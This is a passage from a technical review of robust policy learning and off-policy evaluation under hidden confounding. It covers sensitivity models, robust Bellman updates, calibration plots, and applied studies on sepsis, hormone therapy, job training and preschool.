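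- When the adaptive policy was truly better and the confounding was equally strong, the bounds supported it up to Γ = 4.2.
- When the data contained no confounding, the bounds supported the adaptive policy up to 2.78, and the cruder bound only up to 1.32.

A Γ of 5.6 corresponds to a Λ between 2.4 and 5.6. The simulations also met the most important assumption because the researchers had put the confounding in one known place. If even two to five decisions are confounded, the calculation becomes a nonconvex problem that their technique cannot solve. Beyond about ten steps, too few records follow the new policy for the estimates to be reliable, even without confounding.

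### Confounders drawn afresh at each step

Another way to limit the compounding is to restrict how the hidden factor changes over time. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) contrasts the oil shocks that a central bank responds to when setting interest rates with a patient's socio-economic status. An earthquake in an oil field this quarter is little help in predicting shocks next quarter, whereas a patient's socio-economic status rarely changes between hospital visits.

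If the confounder at each step is drawn independently of everything that happened before, the recorded states form a Markov decision process on their own. The transition probabilities in the records are still biased, but each step can be bounded separately. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, point out that this assumption is partly testable. It is false if earlier states and actions improve a prediction of the next state from the current state and action.

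Their robust Bellman update applies the single-decision closed form to the total $Y_t=R_t+V^-_{t+1}(S_{t+1})$, which is the current reward plus the worst-case value of the next state:

$$Q^-_t(s,a)=E[Y_t\mid s,a]-\big(1-\tilde e(a\mid s)\big)\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\Big(E[Y_t\mid s,a]-C_t(s,a)\Big).$$

As before, $\tilde e$ is the nominal propensity and $C_t$ is the mean of the lowest $1/(1+\Lambda)$ share of recorded outcomes, here the totals $Y_t$. The update is therefore the ordinary mean minus a penalty for how low the worst recorded totals were. At a propensity of 0.5 and Λ = 2, it is 0.75 times the ordinary mean plus 0.25 times the mean of the worst third. If $Y_t$ is equally likely to be 0, 6 or 9, the ordinary mean is 5 and the update gives 3.75. The calculation for step $t-1$ then uses this lower value.

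To learn a policy, Bruns-Smith and Zhou start with the nominal propensities and a value of zero after the last step. They then go backwards through the steps, doing the following at each one:

1. Add each person's reward to the worst-case value of the best action in the next recorded state.
2. For each action, fit the quantile of this total at level $1/(1+\Lambda)$ as a function of the state.
3. Use the quantile to calculate a penalized total for each person, including a correction that makes small errors in the quantile nearly harmless.
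4. Regress the penalized totals on the states to obtain $Q^-_t$, and choose the action with the highest value in each state.

Standard regression software can do all of this. The correction matters a lot when Λ is large. In a simulation with 25 features and Λ = 15, the method chose the wrong action 8.2% of the time without the correction and 0.004% of the time with it.

The bounds are sharp when there are two actions. With more than two, the update can be too pessimistic, because it finds the worst case for each action separately, without requiring the probabilities of all the actions to add up to 1.

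### How the cost grows with the horizon

Because the update applies a penalty one step at a time, the total penalty need not multiply across steps as the weights do. Its size depends on how long the effects of a bad step last. Suppose the state is a single number, and its next value is θ times the current one plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reward at each step is the new value, both actions have the same effect, each propensity is 0.5 and Λ = 2. The table shows how far the worst-case value falls below the ordinary estimate.

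| Share of the state carried over (θ) | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 15 | 57 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 87 | 5,400 |

Bruns-Smith and Zhou derive the same pattern, in which the loss grows in proportion to the horizon when shocks fade, with its square when they last, and exponentially when they build up. Their printed formula has the wrong constant, since it gives zero loss for a single step, so the table applies the update directly. Raising Λ from 2 to 3 would increase every figure in the table by about 55%, so in this model a long horizon can matter far more than a somewhat larger Λ.

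They also applied the method to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. There were 25 possible combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death, and the horizon was 11 steps.

The policy learned without allowing for confounding appeared to do well for most patients. At Λ = 2, its average worst-case value was slightly negative, while the robust policy's average stayed above zero. As Λ rose from 1 to 2.5, the robust policy left many more patients untreated but also gave fluids and vasopressors together more than ten times as often. At Λ = 3, most worst-case values were negative.

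These results show how sensitive the policies are, not how to treat sepsis, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou do not present them as medical advice. Even under the robust policy, almost 1,000 starting states had worst-case values of −1 or lower. The worst possible outcome for a patient is −1, and an exact update would give a state that value only if every recorded path from it ended in death, so many of these values probably reflect errors in the fitted models. The assumption of fresh confounders is also doubtful here, because an unrecorded chronic illness lasts for the whole hospital stay.

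The bounds can also guide experiments if these later become possible. Some algorithms start with very optimistic guesses about the value of actions, then learn by trying actions whose value might be high. Bruns-Smith and Zhou cap those guesses at the best-case values computed from confounded records. In preliminary simulations, this cap improved learning, but using the same records without allowing for confounding made learning worse than using no records.

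### Limiting the transitions instead

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit the transitions directly. In their model, the true probability of any next state is between 1/Λ and Λ times the recorded one. They consider an endless horizon and multiply each later reward by a further discount factor γ, which is below 1, so that the total stays finite. For a given policy, the update is

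$$Q^-(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\left[\frac1\Lambda\,E[V^-(S')\mid s,a]+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)C(s,a)\right],$$

where $C$ is now the lower-tail mean of the next state's worst-case value.

The formula no longer includes the propensity. At Λ = 2, the mean and the worst third have equal weight, so the penalty is twice as large as Bruns-Smith and Zhou's at a propensity of 0.5. The same Λ is therefore a weaker assumption in this model. However, the bounds are sharp for any number of actions, and they also cover changes in the environment between when the data were recorded and when the policy is used.

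Their estimator combines the worst-case values, the fitted quantiles and an estimate of how often the policy would visit each state in the worst case. As with the scores for single decisions, errors in these parts largely cancel. Under the conditions they assume, the estimator is also efficient and comes with ordinary confidence intervals. If some of the parts are wrong, the bounds may widen but remain valid. The method evaluates a given policy and does not search for the best one. It too assumes fresh confounders.

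The earlier *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) keeps the usual limit on the odds of treatment and bounds a policy's average reward per step over an infinite horizon. Kallus and Zhou prove that these bounds are sharp, but they are hard to compute. A linear program can check whether a proposed set of long-run state frequencies is possible, but finding the worst of the possible sets is a nonconvex problem. An exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so they use a gradient method that approximates the bounds. They warn that an analyst who places no restriction on how confounders change over time may have to be "exponentially conservative".

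### Why a persistent confounder breaks the update

The robust update corrects for how doctors chose the current action, but it uses the mix of patients seen in each state under past practice. If a hidden trait persists over time, that mix depends on earlier actions, so a new policy would change it.

Suppose 1,800 patients each face two treatment decisions. Half are fit and will recover, and half are frail and will not. The treatment has no effect. The records omit fitness. At each decision, doctors treat two-thirds of the fit patients and one-third of the frail ones. The recorded state at the second decision is whether the patient has already had a dose.

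After the first decision, 600 fit and 300 frail patients have had one dose. Doctors then give a second dose to 400 of the fit patients and 100 of the frail ones, so 80% of the patients who have two doses recover. The odds of a second dose are 1.25 for the whole group and 0.5 for the frail patients, so the correct limit is Λ = 2.5. With this limit, the update gives a worst-case recovery rate of 0.67 for patients who have had one dose. Everyone treated at the first decision reaches that state, so the calculated worst case for always treating is also 0.67.

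The true recovery rate is 0.50, which is below the supposed worst case. Among patients who had one dose in the past, two-thirds were fit, and 0.67 is the right figure for them. If everyone received the first dose, only half would be fit. The bound would include the true rate only if Λ were at least 6.4. The test for fresh confounders would not detect the problem either, because the state at the second decision already contains the patient's whole treatment history.

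Kallus and Zhou's assumption requires each state to have the same mix of hidden types under the new policy as in the past. A trait fixed for each person can violate this, as fitness does here, although Kallus and Zhou write that their assumption also covers such traits.

Allowing hidden confounders to persist from one decision to the next makes the bounds much wider. Bruns-Smith compared bounds that assume confounders are drawn afresh at each step with bounds from Namkoong and colleagues that do not make this assumption, using four small problems with one confounded decision each. In one problem, the policy's value was 0.70 without confounding. The lower bound was 0.40 with the assumption and 0.03 without it. Bruns-Smith attributes such gaps to persistence, but the tighter bounds also used a limit on how strongly the confounder affects the transitions, so persistence may not explain the whole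 difference.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for reasoning about what would have happened to a patient under a different policy when a hidden confounder stays fixed throughout the patient's record. A parameter Δ limits how much knowing the confounder could change the odds of each next state. To keep the problem manageable, the method finds the worst case separately for each time, state and action, even though the same value of the confounder must apply to all of them. The resulting lower bound is valid under the model but pessimistic.

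They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients without giving it their diabetes status, using ten records from diabetic patients and ten from others. The learned policies improved the total reward by an average of 7.4 for the diabetic patients and 5.0 for the others. The method had predicted improvements of 3.4 and −0.5. With so few records and standard deviations of 7 to 11, these averages are very uncertain.

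The method also assumes that the transition probabilities, averaged over the hidden trait, are known. If doctors knew about the diabetes and acted on it, their records would give biased estimates of those probabilities. The method therefore handles the persistence of the hidden trait but does not correct for confounded treatment choices.

### Assuming only that rewards are bounded

An analyst who cannot defend any value of Λ can fall back on Manski's approach and apply it at every step. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim derived a *causal Bellman equation* of this kind for evaluating a given policy. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to finding the best one. If no reward is below $a_{\min}$, the lower bound for an action $a$ is

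$$\underline Q(s,a)=\tilde e(a\mid s)\Big(E[R\mid s,a]+\gamma\,E\big[\underline V(S')\mid s,a\big]\Big)+\big(1-\tilde e(a\mid s)\big)\Big(a_{\min}+\gamma\min_{s'}\underline V(s')\Big),$$

where $\underline V(s)$ is the highest $\underline Q(s,a)$ in state $s$. For the share of cases in which past decision-makers chose $a$, the equation uses the recorded results. For all the others, it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by a move to the worst state anywhere. With a single decision, as in the running example, this is Manski's lower bound.

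Over many steps, the causal bound can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, every recorded reward was 1, past decision-makers chose each of two actions half the time, and γ = 0.9. The ordinary estimate of the value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The causal bound is 5 if all states are alike. If the records also contain a dead end in which every reward is 0, the bound for the other states falls to 0.91, even if nobody ever moved from them to the dead end. With Λ = 2, the robust update would leave the value of those other states at 10, because they have no bad recorded outcomes to put more weight on.

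Li and colleagues built this bound into a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from a game screen. For the action that appears in the records, the network learns from the recorded reward and next screen as usual. For every other action, it learns from the lowest possible reward and the lowest value among a random sample of screens. If the sample misses the worst screen, the learned value can be higher than the true bound.

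The researchers tested the method on 12 Atari video games. An expert program that saw the whole screen supplied the records. For the learners, the researchers covered the parts of the screen that the expert appeared to rely on, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, which made those parts hidden confounders. In Pong, the expert tended to aim for the centre when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better than they were.

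The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert.

| Learner, after one million steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal bound, expert's records | 1.04 |
| Standard network, expert's records | 0.10 |
| Standard network with memory, expert's records | 0.09 |
| Standard network, learning from its own play | 0.13 |

The causal method had the best score of the four learners in every game and beat the expert in seven. In Pong it scored 21.0, while the others lost by more than 20 points. It often learned a cautious style of play that did not need the covered information. In Gopher, for example, it waited near the centre until the gopher surfaced, whereas the expert followed it through its tunnels.

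These scores are impressive but are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear. The equation assumes that a new confounder is drawn at each step, but an opponent's paddle stays close to its previous position. The network that learned from its own play typically began to improve after three million steps, so its low score at one million partly reflects the early cut-off.

The bound also gives low values to actions that the expert rarely chose, which encourages imitation. Imitating an expert can work well with or without confounding, and none of the three comparison methods penalized rare actions in a similar way. The results therefore do not show how much of the gain came from handling confounding. If the past decision-makers had chosen badly, the same penalty could keep the learner from choosing a better action that they seldom tried.

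## What robustness costs

A robust policy can do worse than an ordinary one for three reasons. If hidden confounding is weaker than the analyst assumed, the policy gives up a real benefit. If the bounds are looser than the assumption requires, the policy gives up a benefit that would exist even under the assumed confounding. Worst-case values are also harder to estimate than ordinary averages, and estimation errors lead to worse choices. Better methods can reduce the losses from loose bounds and estimation errors, but the loss from assuming too much confounding is inherent in being cautious.

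### The costs in the running example

At Λ = 2, the policy that maximizes worst-case improvement treats nobody. Compared with treating everyone, this forgoes a gain of 0.20 in the recovery rate if there is no hidden confounding and avoids a loss of 0.075 in the worst case. If one of these two cases must be true, treating everyone gives the higher expected recovery rate unless the probability of the worst case exceeds 0.20/0.275, or about 73%. A decision-maker who declines to treat at a lower probability is giving more weight to a recovery that treatment prevents than to one missed for lack of treatment. That weighting may be reasonable in medicine, but it is not derived from the records.

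Loose bounds add a loss without adding any protection against hidden confounding. At Λ = 1.6, the sharp bound shows that treating everyone raises the recovery rate by at least 0.016. Kallus and Zhou's looser bounds include zero, so their method would treat nobody and give up a gain of at least 0.016, or 0.20 if there is no confounding.

The worst-case estimate is less precise than the ordinary one. With 1,000 patients, the ordinary estimate of the recovery rate under universal treatment has a standard error of about 0.020. The estimate of the lowest possible rate at Λ = 2 has a standard error of about 0.031, because the scores used to compute it vary more from patient to patient. An analyst would need about 2.3 times as many records to estimate the worst case as precisely as the ordinary average.

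### Simulations with known effects

Hess and colleagues simulated data in which a hidden factor improved people's outcomes and also made treatment more likely, so treatment looked better than it was. They compared two standard methods, which assume no hidden confounding, with Kallus and Zhou's method and their own method, which uses sharp bounds. The table shows the average gain over deciding each person's treatment by coin toss, with signs converted so that higher is better. The last row follows from the simulation's formulas.

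| True Λ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Standard doubly robust method | 1.30 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Kallus and Zhou | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Hess and colleagues | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Treating nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At Λ = 2, confounding was too weak to distort the standard methods' results much, and the sharp method gained 0.19 less than simple weighting. At Λ = 6, the standard methods had lost most of their gain, while the sharp method kept most of its own.

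Both robust methods had an advantage that a real analyst would lack, because Hess and colleagues set Λ to the value they had used to generate the data. (The match was not exact. The hidden factor was equally common at every value of the recorded feature, which pushed some people's odds of treatment beyond the limit.)

The gap between the two robust methods overstates the benefit of sharper bounds, because the methods also have different objectives. The newer method optimizes worst-case value, while the older one optimizes worst-case improvement over its baseline. The older method's gain approached zero as it fell back to that baseline, so the baseline was evidently the coin toss.

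Treatment does harm on average in this simulation, so treating nobody would have gained 1.00 at every strength of confounding. That equals the sharp method's result at Λ = 4 and beats every method in the table at Λ = 6 and above. The older method would also have gained 1.00 by falling back to its baseline if that baseline had been to treat nobody. The same fallback would have performed poorly in a simulation where treatment helped on average.

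In a cleaner comparison of the bounds, Jin and colleagues simulated 2,000 records with a true Λ of 4.48 and varied the assumed Λ from 1.1 to 33. Their formulas imply that treatment helps about 59% of people. Compared with treating nobody, treating exactly those people would raise the average outcome by 0.23, while treating everyone would raise it by 0.10.

A standard method treated 95% of people. Kallus and Zhou's method treated far fewer as soon as the assumed Λ rose, while the sharp worst-case-improvement policy treated gradually fewer. Both methods maximize the worst-case improvement over treating nobody, so the criterion cannot explain the difference. But they use different estimation methods, and their policies would not be identical even at Λ = 1.

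The sharp worst-case-improvement policy performed best at an assumed Λ of about 2.7, well below the true value. The simulated confounder, like fitness in the running example, was less damaging than the worst confounder of the same strength. An analyst who knew the true Λ and used it would therefore have been too cautious in this simulation.

When Λ was set above its true value, the policy chosen by worst-case value did better, because the policy chosen by worst-case improvement treated too few people. The two policies' results cross exactly at the true Λ, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that the two criteria are complementary. The theory does not imply that the crossing must fall there, so there is no reason to expect it in other data.

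### When the assumed limit is wrong

Hess and colleagues also fixed the true Λ at 7 and varied the assumed Λ from 1 to 100. Their method kept a clear advantage over the standard doubly robust method even at 100. Kallus and Zhou's method improved as the assumed Λ rose towards 7, then quickly fell back to the baseline.

This stability is partly due to the criterion, since worst-case value does not require a guaranteed gain over a baseline. But this is only one simulation, and in the job-training application below, different values of Λ give very different policies.

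In another experiment, Hess and colleagues varied the number of training records and compared their corrected estimator with one that inserts the fitted functions directly into the formula for the same sharp bounds. The corrected estimator produced better policies when there were few records, and its policies kept improving as records were added. Because both estimators use the same bounds and criterion, this experiment isolates the effect of estimation error better than the others do.

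Kallus and Zhou's simulation was much smaller, with 200 records in each of 50 datasets. The hidden factor indicated which patients would do better with treatment, and it shifted the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5. Kallus and Zhou compared their method, with and without a budget for the adversary, against inverse propensity weighting and a causal forest, which estimates treatment effects by averaging many decision trees. Both standard methods did worse than the robust ones. The researchers attribute this to the false assumption of no hidden confounding, rather than to the algorithms. In a version with three treatments, their search for the best policy became noisier because the policy had more parameters.

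### Adding confounding to trial data

Data from a randomized trial allow a more realistic test. Researchers can delete records selectively to create confounding, learn a policy from the remaining records, and estimate the policy's true value from the original randomized data.

Hess and colleagues did this with the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, heparin, both drugs and neither in patients who had just had a stroke. The aim was to lengthen survival. From the training data, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure. They then removed blood pressure from the records, which made it a hidden confounder.

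Their method produced the best policy of all those tested, and did so at an assumed Λ of 24. It did poorly only at very small values of Λ. Kallus and Zhou's method again fell back to the baseline as Λ grew.

But Λ = 24 is far larger than this confounding required. If the four options were equally common in the trial, the deletions could have changed anyone's odds of any treatment by a factor of at most about 3.1. Where half of a group had high blood pressure, the factor was about 1.9. The need to cover the confounding therefore cannot explain why 24 worked better than, say, 4. Hess and colleagues attribute the poor results at small Λ partly to the extra functions their method has to estimate, so estimation error may have influenced the whole pattern.

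They ran a similar test on data from a trial of home visits for infants, with simulated test scores as the outcome. The gain over a random policy was 0.32 for inverse propensity weighting and 2.19 for the standard doubly robust method. Their method gained 2.42 at Λ = 1 and reached a maximum of 3.05 at Λ = 1.6. The gain from Kallus and Zhou's method stayed within 0.03 of zero at every Λ from 1 to 2.3.

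Hess and colleagues attribute that last result to excessive caution, but at Λ = 1 the older method makes no allowance for hidden confounding, so caution cannot explain why it gained nothing there. Noisy weights or a failed search for the best policy are more likely explanations. The procedure for creating confounding, as described, is also doubtful, because deleting 60% of the infants with below-average measurements from both the visited and the unvisited group would leave the odds of treatment unchanged.

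### Hormone therapy, scored on a trial

Kallus and Zhou's main case study used data with naturally occurring confounding. They learned policies from the Women's Health Initiative's observational records of 48,458 women and evaluated them on 13,594 women from its randomized trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, where lower is better. The estimated average effect of hormones was −0.94 in the observational data (standard error 0.38) and +0.64 in the trial (standard error 0.26). An analyst with only the observational data would have concluded that hormones lower blood pressure, but in the trial they raised it.

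Hormones also relieve menopausal symptoms. To represent such benefits, Kallus and Zhou subtracted an artificial bonus of 0 to 1.5 points from the blood pressure of every treated woman. With a bonus of 0.64, treating everyone and treating nobody are equally good on average in the trial. The table shows how much better the robust policies scored than treating nobody, with signs converted so that positive numbers mean better.

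| Assumed Λ | No bonus | Bonus 0.64 | Bonus 1.07 | Bonus 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| 1.15 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.99 | −1.28 |
| 1.28 | +0.01 | +0.20 | +0.12 | −0.67 |
| 1.42 | +0.07 | +0.25 | +0.13 | −0.16 |
| 1.65 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

With almost no allowance for confounding, the policies did worse than treating nobody at every bonus. With a bonus of 0.64, they did better than treating nobody once Λ reached about 1.17. The gain peaked at a Λ of 1.42 and had nearly disappeared by 1.65. With bonuses above about 1.2, the robust policies gained almost nothing at any Λ. Where the gains were moderate, the policies tended to treat younger women, which fits the medical view that hormones carry less risk soon after menopause.

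The scores are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. With a bonus of 1.50, treating everyone in the trial would improve the average outcome by about 0.86, but the policy learned at Λ = 1.03 scored 0.82 worse than treating nobody. For that loss to be real, hormones would have to raise blood pressure by more than 2.3 points on average among the women the policy treats, compared with 0.64 among all women.

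Noise is a more likely explanation. The scoring formula multiplies each woman's whole outcome by a weight. If outcomes are readings of around 130 and a policy treats 30% of the women, chance differences in how many of them the trial assigned to each arm would typically move the score by about 1.2 points. Kallus and Zhou give no standard errors for the scores. The opposite signs of the two average effects are therefore much stronger evidence of danger in the observational data than any single figure in the table.

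### Calibration plots

An analyst without a trial cannot make such a table. As a substitute, Kallus and Zhou propose a *calibration plot*, which shows how each candidate policy would fare if the true limit differed from the one used to learn it. The analyst takes these steps:

1. Choose a list of values of Λ and learn a robust policy at each.
2. Compute the worst-case improvement of every policy at every Λ on the list.
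3. Draw one curve per policy, with Λ on the horizontal axis.

To see what the curves reveal, add a second group of 1,000 patients to the running example. Doctors treated half of them, and 90% of the treated and 50% of the untreated recovered. Worst-case improvement over treating nobody selects treating both groups if Λ is below 5/3, treating only the second group if Λ is between 5/3 and 5, and treating nobody above that. These are the sharp worst-case improvements, averaged over all 2,000 patients:

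| Λ used for evaluation | Treat both groups | Treat only the second group | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.17 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.075 | +0.11 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.09 | +0.03 | 0 |

If there is no hidden confounding, treating only the second group yields a gain 0.10 smaller than treating both. But it guarantees a gain at Λ = 4, where treating both groups could do harm. An analyst who considers Λ = 4 possible but unlikely can weigh that guarantee against the smaller gain without first choosing a single value of Λ.

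In the hormone study, the plot showed that a policy learned at Λ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if confounding reached 1.1 to 1.2. Kallus and Zhou suggest that a policy learned at about 1.14 would be safe up to 1.2 and would lose little if confounding were weaker.

The trial scores do not support that suggestion. The policies learned at Λ = 1.13 and 1.15 both did worse than treating nobody at 12 of the 15 bonus sizes. Noise may explain some of this. But the plot is based only on the confounded records, so readers can use it to compare the consequences of different limits but not to tell which limit is high enough. In Kallus and Zhou's version, the curves also use their loose bound, which can make a policy look more dangerous than the assumed confounding allows.

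### Job training and preschool

Jin and colleagues applied their method to two social programmes. The first application uses data on 9,223 applicants from the US job-training study mentioned earlier. A lottery decided who was eligible for training, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment, so hidden factors such as motivation may have influenced who took part. The outcome was earnings over 30 months, minus the programme's cost of $1,216 per participant. Each rule could use one cut-off for years of education and one for previous earnings.

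The recommended group shrank as Λ grew:

| Λ | Highest worst-case value | Highest worst-case improvement over training nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train people with more than 7.5 years of education and earnings below $40,800, which is nearly everyone | The same rule |
| 1.5 | A more selective rule | Train almost nobody |
| 2 | Train people with at least 10.5 years of education and earnings below $35,144 | Train almost nobody |
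| 2.5 and above | Train about 4.6% | Train almost nobody |

Jin and colleagues focus on the rule at Λ = 2, but their own calibration gives a Λ of 4.5 for worst-case value and 2.5 for worst-case improvement. At those values, the rules chosen under both criteria assign training to hardly anyone. The rule that assigns training to better-educated people with low earnings therefore depends on assuming less confounding than the calibration suggests.

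A minimax-regret policy that uses the eligibility lottery as an instrument would train about 96% of the same applicants. Jin and colleagues object that such a high share offers little guidance for targeting. But training nearly everyone would be right if nearly everyone benefits, so the high share is not evidence against the policy. The three recommendations differ because they use different criteria and assumptions, and the study does not check any of them against known effects of compulsory training.

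The second application concerns Head Start, a US preschool programme for children from low-income families. Of 3,826 children, 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 attended other preschools and 1,051 attended none. The outcome was the child's score on a vocabulary test. The rules were decision trees of depth two that used family income, the mother's score on an aptitude test, and the child's weight at birth and at preschool entry.

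At Λ = 1, the tree assigned no children to Head Start and assigned children from poor families to preschools that charge fees. From Λ = 1.5, it assigned children to Head Start if their families had low incomes and their mothers had very low test scores. These made up 5.1% of children for Λ from 1.5 to 3 and 7.6% for Λ from 3.5 to 4. At Λ = 3.6, which Jin and colleagues chose by benchmarking, the tree assigned most of the other children to no preschool.

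Jin and colleagues consider the robust tree more sensible because it matches the programme's mission, but that match does not show that these children learn more at Head Start than elsewhere. The tree may partly reproduce past enrolment, because worst-case value tends to favour whichever option was common in the past, and Head Start was presumably most common among the poorest families.

When the trees could also assign the option of leaving the choice to the family, they assigned it to 91% of children at Λ = 1.5 and 96% at Λ = 2 and above. At these values of Λ, the data support little beyond leaving most families' choices alone.

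### How much caution the evidence supports

One objection to so much caution is that real confounders are unlikely to be as damaging as the worst case. Kallus and Zhou respond to this objection by limiting the adversary with a budget. The simulation by Jin and colleagues supports the objection, since the worst-case-improvement policy performed best when Λ was set well below its true value.

The argument for caution is that ignoring hidden confounding measurably harms results. In simulations by Hess and colleagues, the standard methods lost nearly all of their gain once Λ reached 6. In the hormone data, the observational estimate of the effect on blood pressure had the wrong sign. However, the simulations have confounding built in, and differences between the women in the two hormone studies may explain part of the sign reversal.

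Such damage justifies allowing for some confounding, but not necessarily preparing for the worst confounder of a given strength. In both the hormone study and Jin and colleagues' simulation, worst-case improvement gave the best results at a moderate Λ and lost benefits at larger values.

Some kinds of robustness sacrifice less performance. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) studied policies that guard against changes in the population instead of hidden confounding, and found that they remained competitive when no change occurred. With hidden confounding, the loss in performance depends heavily on Λ, and the researchers could identify the best Λ only because they had simulated outcomes or a randomized trial to check against.

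## What observational data can say about the assumed limit

The guarantees of all these methods depend on Λ being large enough. No number of records of features, treatments and outcomes can show whether it is. This can be proved by filling in the missing outcomes in different ways that all fit the same records.

### Why no dataset can refute a limit

In any set of records where people with the same features received different treatments, each person's outcome is recorded under the treatment they received and missing under the other.

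1. For each treated person, draw the missing outcome at random from the recorded outcomes of untreated people with the same features.
2. For each untreated person, draw it from the recorded outcomes of treated people with the same features.
3. Compare the treated and untreated people in the completed population. Among those with the same features, each potential outcome now has the same distribution in both groups, so there is no hidden confounding.

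The completed population matches every record and satisfies the marginal sensitivity model with Λ = 1. It also satisfies the model with Λ = 2 or Λ = 20, because a factor of 1 lies within any larger limit. The records therefore cannot rule out any value of Λ.

Observational data also cannot rule out confounding beyond the chosen limit. In the running example, let $q$ be the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with treatment. The odds of treatment were $0.7/q$ for patients who would recover with treatment and $0.3/(1-q)$ for those who would not, compared with 1 for the whole group.

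| Untreated patients who would have recovered with treatment | Odds of treatment, if treatment would bring recovery | Odds of treatment, if it would not | Smallest Λ that allows this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 40% | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 17.5% | 4 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 0% | 350 to 0 | 0.3 | No finite value |

All five rows produce the same records, so an analyst who assumes Λ = 2 cannot tell from the records whether the assumption is right, as in the first three rows, or wrong, as in the last two.

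The balancing constraints narrow the range of policy values under a given Λ, but they provide no evidence about Λ itself. They use the records to reject some weights, but the nominal weights lie within the limits at every Λ and balance every recorded feature, so at least one set of weights always remains. In the eight-patient example, the constraints excluded weights that made a third of the population young, but a weight of 2 for everyone satisfies them at any Λ.

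Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* that even the assumption that some finite Λ is large enough is untestable. In their view, someone who knew nothing about the hidden confounders would have to set Λ to infinity.

### How strong would the confounder have to be?

An analyst can avoid choosing Λ by calculating the value at which a conclusion no longer holds, then asking whether a confounder that strong could have gone unnoticed. This approach follows Cornfield's 1959 argument about smoking.

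Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden trait causes the extra lung cancer among smokers. Let $p_1$ be the share of smokers with the trait and $p_0$ the share of non-smokers. Let $r_1$ be the risk of lung cancer with the trait and $r_0$ the risk without it. The ratio of the two groups' cancer rates is then

$$\frac{p_1r_1+(1-p_1)r_0}{p_0r_1+(1-p_0)r_0}\;\le\;\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

We can check the inequality by multiplying the denominator by $p_1/p_0$. The first term becomes $p_1r_1$, the same as in the numerator, and the second becomes $(p_1/p_0-p_1)\,r_0$, which is at least the numerator's $(1-p_1)\,r_0$ because the trait is more common among smokers. So if smokers have nine times the cancer rate of non-smokers, the trait must be at least nine times as common among them.

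A factor of exactly nine would be enough only if nobody without the trait ever got lung cancer. More generally, if the trait is $a$ times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by $b$, it can produce a ratio of at most

$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

A trait ten times as common among smokers would therefore have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 81. If the two ratios were equal, each would have to be about 17.5. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) derives an inequality that also covers several hidden confounders at once and confounders with more than two levels.

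The calculation shows how strong the trait must be, but whether such a trait could exist unnoticed is a judgment about smoking and biology. For the marginal sensitivity model, Baitairian and colleagues suggest asking whether an unobserved difference between otherwise similar people could change the odds of treatment by as much as the critical value. In the running example, this means asking whether doctors might have acted on something unrecorded that changed the odds by a factor of 5/3. Most people who know how doctors choose patients would probably say yes.

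Critical values can also describe a whole policy. If each group can be treated separately, the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over treating nobody treats exactly those groups whose critical value exceeds Λ. An analyst can therefore list the groups with their critical values, such as 5/3 and 5 in the earlier two-group example, and let the decision-maker choose the cutoff.

The critical value depends on the conclusion being tested. If treatment in the running example is worth giving only when it raises the recovery rate by at least 0.05, the critical value falls from 1.67 to 1.47. Accounting for sampling error can lower it even more. Baitairian and colleagues applied their survival bounds to data on 686 German breast cancer patients to examine whether adding the drug tamoxifen to chemotherapy improved recurrence-free survival at five years. The critical value was 1.47 for the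 estimated bounds but only 1.09 for their 95% confidence interval.

A conclusion with an infinite critical value can still depend on the sensitivity model. Suppose all 500 treated patients in the running example had recovered, along with half of the untreated. Under the model, the effect is at least +0.25 for any finite Λ, whereas Manski's lower bound for the same data is −0.25. The entire difference arises because the model assumes that untreated patients, if treated, could not have had an outcome that no treated patient had.

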